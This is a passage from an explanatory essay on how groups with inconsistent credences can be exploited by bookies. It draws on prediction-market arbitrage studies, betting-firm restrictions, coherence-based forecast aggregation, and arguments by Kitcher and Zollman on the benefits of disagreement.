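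The gaps appear between prices on related questions. In an election with three candidates, each candidate has a separate list of offers, so the crowd's prices can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose NO tickets on the three cost $0.55, $0.65 and $0.70. An outsider can buy all three for $1.90 and collect $2, since two of the candidates must lose. Like three people who each back a different horse, the sellers may each think their own price fair, but together they lose $0.10 whoever wins.

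Saguillo and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched for such trades in Polymarket questions that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. Starting from 86 million orders, they looked for accounts that had bought a full set of tickets within about an hour for less than the set would pay, or had made the equivalent sales. They estimate that traders made $39.6 million this way. The largest part, $17.3 million, came from buying NO tickets on every answer to a question. Ten accounts made $8.2 million of the total, and the most successful account made $2 million from 4,049 transactions.

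This method counts some profits that were never certain. A trader might buy a YES ticket for $0.60 and then, after some news, a NO ticket for $0.30. The pair cost her $0.90 and must pay $1, but she would have lost money if the news had gone the other way. Saguillo and colleagues also let a trader leave out very unlikely answers, which makes the profit only nearly certain.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used a stricter test. They counted a profit only if the account put together a complete set within ten minutes, or bought NO tickets and exchanged them with Polymarket within about ten seconds. They ignored YES and NO tickets on the same question, because Polymarket treats an offer to buy one as an offer to sell the other. For the year that Saguillo and colleagues studied, they found $291,424, about a hundredth of the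 $29 million in the earlier count for trades across several answers. The stricter test will have missed some real cases, so the true figure for that year is probably between the two. Their total for all the periods they covered was $1.12 million. Almost all of that came from a sample of 259 million trades, so it was less than half a cent per trade.

An outsider can also profit from inconsistent prices on linked questions. A basketball team can't win by two points or more without winning, just as the Mars rover couldn't land without launching. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded the standing offers on 173 games in February and March 2026, so they could see opportunities whether or not anyone took them. On 290 occasions, the prices for winning and for winning by some margin were inconsistent enough to guarantee a profit. The typical occasion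 lasted 16 seconds and offered a return of about 1%. In three quarters of them, an outsider could have bought only about 15 tickets at those prices.

Larger gaps persist between exchanges. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms and found that prices for the same event differed by 2–4% on average. Two exchanges with different prices are like Christensen's husband and wife, but they are harder to exploit. The outsider has to leave money on both exchanges until the bets are settled. He also has to read the rules, because bets that look identical may not be. Kalshi, another exchange, settled bets on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket used LaGuardia Airport.

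### Who lost the money?

None of these studies tracks who lost the money. In a Dutch book against a crowd, which members lose depends on the outcome, and some make money.

More is known about gains and losses from all kinds of trading. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users made 76.5% of the profits. Winners tended to post offers and wait, while losers tended to accept posted offers. Pew Research Center (2026) followed a sample of 11,989 accounts for six weeks and found that more than half lost money. The typical loss was less than $2, but 9% of accounts lost more than $1,000. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that people who made only one trade on Kalshi's election markets lost 56% of what they traded, while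 those who made more than 5,000 trades gained 1.5%.

Bad forecasts and fees can cause all of these losses, so the figures don't show how much came from inconsistent prices. Most traders also don't share money or a goal. The evidence shows that outsiders can find and exploit inconsistencies in a crowd's prices, but not how often couples, firms or political parties lose shared money this way.

### Does coherence make forecasts better?

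A group might try to protect itself by repairing its members' credences, and forecasting researchers have tested whether this also makes the group more accurate. In 2008, Predd and three colleagues proposed a way to combine forecasts from experts who are incoherent or who answer only some of the questions. Their method repairs and pools the experts' credences in one step, using squared distance. On real forecasts, it compared well with rival methods in accuracy.

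Karvetski and colleagues went further in 2013 by giving more weight to more coherent forecasters. They asked people extra, logically related questions, used the answers to adjust each person's credences to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose credences needed less adjustment. In two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. The extra questions can help partly because people often say 0.5 when they have no idea. Someone who gives 0.5 to each of four answers, only one of which can be right, reveals that she is guessing.

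Least-squares repair always lowers an incoherent person's squared penalty, as it did for Ruth. Weighting by coherence works only if coherent people also tend to know more, which was true in these studies but needn't be true elsewhere. Neither step protects members who keep betting separately.

### Competition between bookies

An outsider's profit also depends on whether he has rivals. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive economy no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. This holds even if her preferences change over time in ways a single seller could exploit, and even if she is wrong about what she will want later.

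Suppose a man pays a travel agent $20 on Monday to move his holiday from June to July, and another $20 on Tuesday to move it back. If the changes cost agents nothing, a second agent can profit by charging $15 for each, and a third by charging $10. Competition pushes the fee towards zero, and at zero the man can change his mind as often as he likes without losing money.

If each change has a real cost, competition can't push the fee below that cost. In a 2004 version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson conclude that people are then likely to lose money in this way only if they mispredict their own behaviour. A man who knew on Monday that he would change back on Tuesday could avoid both fees.

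Competition would help Christensen's couple too. A rival to their bookie could offer the husband $0.30 for a rain ticket instead of $0.25 and charge the wife $0.45 instead of $0.50. Other bookies could narrow the gap further, until the husband was in effect selling to his wife. Something like this may have happened on Polymarket. Gebele and colleagues found that the median profit from exchanging a set of NO tickets fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about $0.08 by early 2026, though they note that changes in the market could also explain the fall.

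But a group that loses little money may still have many inconsistent members. Laibson and Yariv point out that we can't infer from the absence of Dutch books whether consumers have standard preferences.

### Rules about who bets and how much

A group that can't rely on competition can protect itself with rules that don't require anyone to change their opinions. The simplest is to let only one person bet with the group's money. If Christensen's wife places all the couple's bets and her credences are coherent, no bookie can be sure of a profit. But the bets then won't reflect what her husband knows.

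They could instead divide the subjects, so that he bets on the weather and she bets on football. This is safe if both are coherent and any result in one subject can occur with any result in the other, because a single probability function can then match all the credences they bet on. It fails if the subjects are linked. For example, if one handled bets on rain and the other bets on rain with wind, a bookie could exploit them as the bookie exploited Pettigrew's pair.

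Another rule is to compare the members' bets before making them. If the couple sent every offer to a shared list, they would notice that they were about to sell a ticket for $0.25 and buy the same ticket for $0.50, and they could cancel both trades without discussing the weather. Cancelling the tickets afterwards wouldn't bring back the dollar they had lost.

Connected bets are harder to spot when they aren't identical. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to search 46,360 pairs of questions about the 2024 American election for logical links that an arbitrageur could use. The model and an automatic check left 374 candidates, and the researchers kept 13 after reading them. An exchange can connect some bets itself if it knows which answers exclude one another. Kalshi releases money from a customer's account when her bets on such answers partly cancel out. Polymarket lets traders exchange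 NO tickets for cash and YES tickets before the result is known, but not the reverse. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 periods of profitable mispricing in the direction that traders could exchange and 2,098 in the direction they couldn't.

A cap on stakes limits the group's loss but doesn't prevent it. If each member of the couple may trade only one ticket, together they can lose at most $0.25 on rain.

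Betting firms use such caps against their own customers. Here the firms are the group with conflicting prices, and a customer who bets with several of them plays the bookie's part. Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues collected several firms' odds on 2,132 football matches in the 2012–13 season for *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*. In 545 of the matches, a customer could have guaranteed a profit by betting with different firms. But about half of these opportunities required a bet on the favourite at a firm that changes its odds rarely and restricts customers who seem well informed. In one case the paper describes, a firm raised a woman's limit after she lost £23,000 on horse races, then cut it to £1 the next day when she won £47,000.

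These restrictions are common in Britain. SBC News (2025) reports that large betting firms had restricted 643,779 of the almost 15 million accounts in data collected by the Gambling Commission, the regulator. The Commission found that the most common restriction was a limit on stakes. The law firm Wiggin reports that 47% of restricted customers were in profit over the life of their accounts, compared with 25% of all customers. The firms therefore restrict many winners, but just over half of the customers they restrict had not made a profit.

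Members can also insist on a margin. Suppose the husband sells rain tickets only for at least $0.125 more than his credence, and his wife buys only for at least $0.125 less than hers. His lowest price and her highest are then both $0.375, so the bookie makes nothing. If everyone uses the same margin, it costs the bookie that amount per ticket. The smallest margin that makes a group safe therefore equals the most he could guarantee himself without it, using stakes that sum to 1.

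When disagreements are small, a margin makes members turn down few of the bets they like. But ten people who are each certain of a different horse would need a margin of $0.90 and have to turn down almost every bet they liked.

### Betting inside the group

Members who disagree can also bet with each other before they deal with anyone else. Suppose Iris has credence 0.8 in *A* and Hugo has 0.4. Each has $120 and *logarithmic utility*, meaning that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money one already has, so a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with $60 as to someone with $120.

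At first, neither Hugo's nor Iris's wealth depends on whether *A* is true, so each prices a small ticket at their own credence. A bookie could buy one from Hugo for 0.40 times its payout and sell it to Iris for 0.80 times its payout. Instead, Iris buys 100 tickets from Hugo at $0.60 each, exactly the number she wants to buy and he wants to sell at that price.

| | Wealth if *A* is true | Wealth if *A* is false | Expected wealth by own credence |
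|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | $160 | $60 | $140 |
| Hugo | $80 | $180 | $140 |
| **Together** | **$240** | **$240** | |

Both expect to gain $20, though their total wealth can't change. Neither has changed their mind about *A*, but both have changed what they will pay for another ticket. Iris would now be much richer if *A* were true, so an extra dollar would be worth less to her in that case. To find her new price, multiply each credence by the value of a dollar in that outcome:

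- for *A*, 0.8 × 1/160 = 0.0050;
- for not-*A*, 0.2 × 1/60 = 0.0033.

*A* accounts for 0.0050 of the total of 0.0083, so she will pay 0.60 times the payout for another small ticket. For Hugo, the two products are 0.4 × 1/80 = 0.0050 and 0.6 × 1/180 = 0.0033, which give the same price. The bookie can buy and sell at 0.60, so he gains nothing.

Larger bets don't help him. Extra dollars are worth less and less to both of them, so neither will accept a bet of any size unless its average payoff, calculated with probability 0.6 for *A*, is at least zero. The average payoff of all their bets together is then also at least zero, so their combined bets can't lose money both if *A* is true and if it is false.

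Economists call the 0.6 a *risk-neutral probability*. A risk-neutral person values every dollar equally however rich she is, so she prices tickets at her actual credence. Iris now prices small bets as if she were risk-neutral with credence 0.6, although her credence is still 0.8. Players in a game need to share only their risk-neutral probabilities to be jointly coherent. Nau's *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* shows that when risk-averse players share them, their expected payoffs are efficient, meaning that no other arrangement would be better for all of them by their own judgment. The bookie's profit from Iris and Hugo would have come from a trade they could have made with each other.

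The arrangement also works well when people learn something new. If people trade on every possible outcome until their prices match, and then all learn the same thing, their prices still match. Those who predicted well gain money. If *A* is true, Iris will have twice as much money as Hugo, so her opinion will count for twice as much in the price of their next bet. Pettigrew's rule for changing the weights in an average would also have changed their weights from equal to two to one.

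Christensen's couple can't use this method because they share a bank account. If the husband loses $5 to his wife, their joint wealth doesn't change, so neither do the prices they will accept. They would first have to divide some of the money and care separately about their shares. The method also works only for people who dislike risk, because two risk-neutral people would keep betting at their original credences until one of them ran out of money to stake.

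### What agreement can cost

If Iris and Hugo had both adopted credence 0.6, they would also have been safe from the bookie, but they might have lost the benefits of diverse opinions. Easwaran and Stern cite the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Kevin Zollman, among others, on those benefits.

Kitcher's 1990 argument is about how scientists divide their work. Suppose ten scientists agree that one of two methods can solve a problem, and all have credence 0.6 in the first method and 0.4 in the second. Each scientist who uses the right method has an independent 1/2 chance of success. If all ten choose the method they think more likely, the probability that at least one of them solves the problem is 0.60. If five work on each method, the probability is 0.97.

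Disagreement could produce such a split without anyone planning it, but a director could also produce it by assigning the work. Kitcher pointed out that ambition might do it too. If the successful scientists share a prize equally, someone working on the first method with nine others expects about 6% of it, but would expect 20% if she switched to the neglected method. This group needs its members to work on different methods, which they can do while agreeing on every credence. Agreeing on a price for joint bets would not harm them as long as they could still choose different methods.

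Zollman's 2010 argument is a stronger challenge to agreement, because it concerns opinions that change as evidence comes in. In his computer simulations, scientists choose between two theories, test the one they currently favour, and see some of their colleagues' results. If everyone sees all the results, a few unlucky early ones can persuade the whole community to drop the better theory, and then nobody collects the evidence that would change their minds. Communities in which each scientist saw only a few colleagues' results settled on the better theory more often, though they took longer. Scientists who began with strong opinions had a similar effect, because they kept testing a theory after others would have given up. His historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers abandoned it after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, and returned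 to it only in the 1980s.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran such models in 2017 and found that limiting communication helped only when the theories were hard to tell apart, for instance because they worked almost equally well or because each test was small. For easier problems, sharing everything was faster and about as reliable. A research group facing a hard problem therefore has some reason to let its members keep disagreeing, and if it also has money to protect, it can adopt a rule about bets without requiring them to agree.
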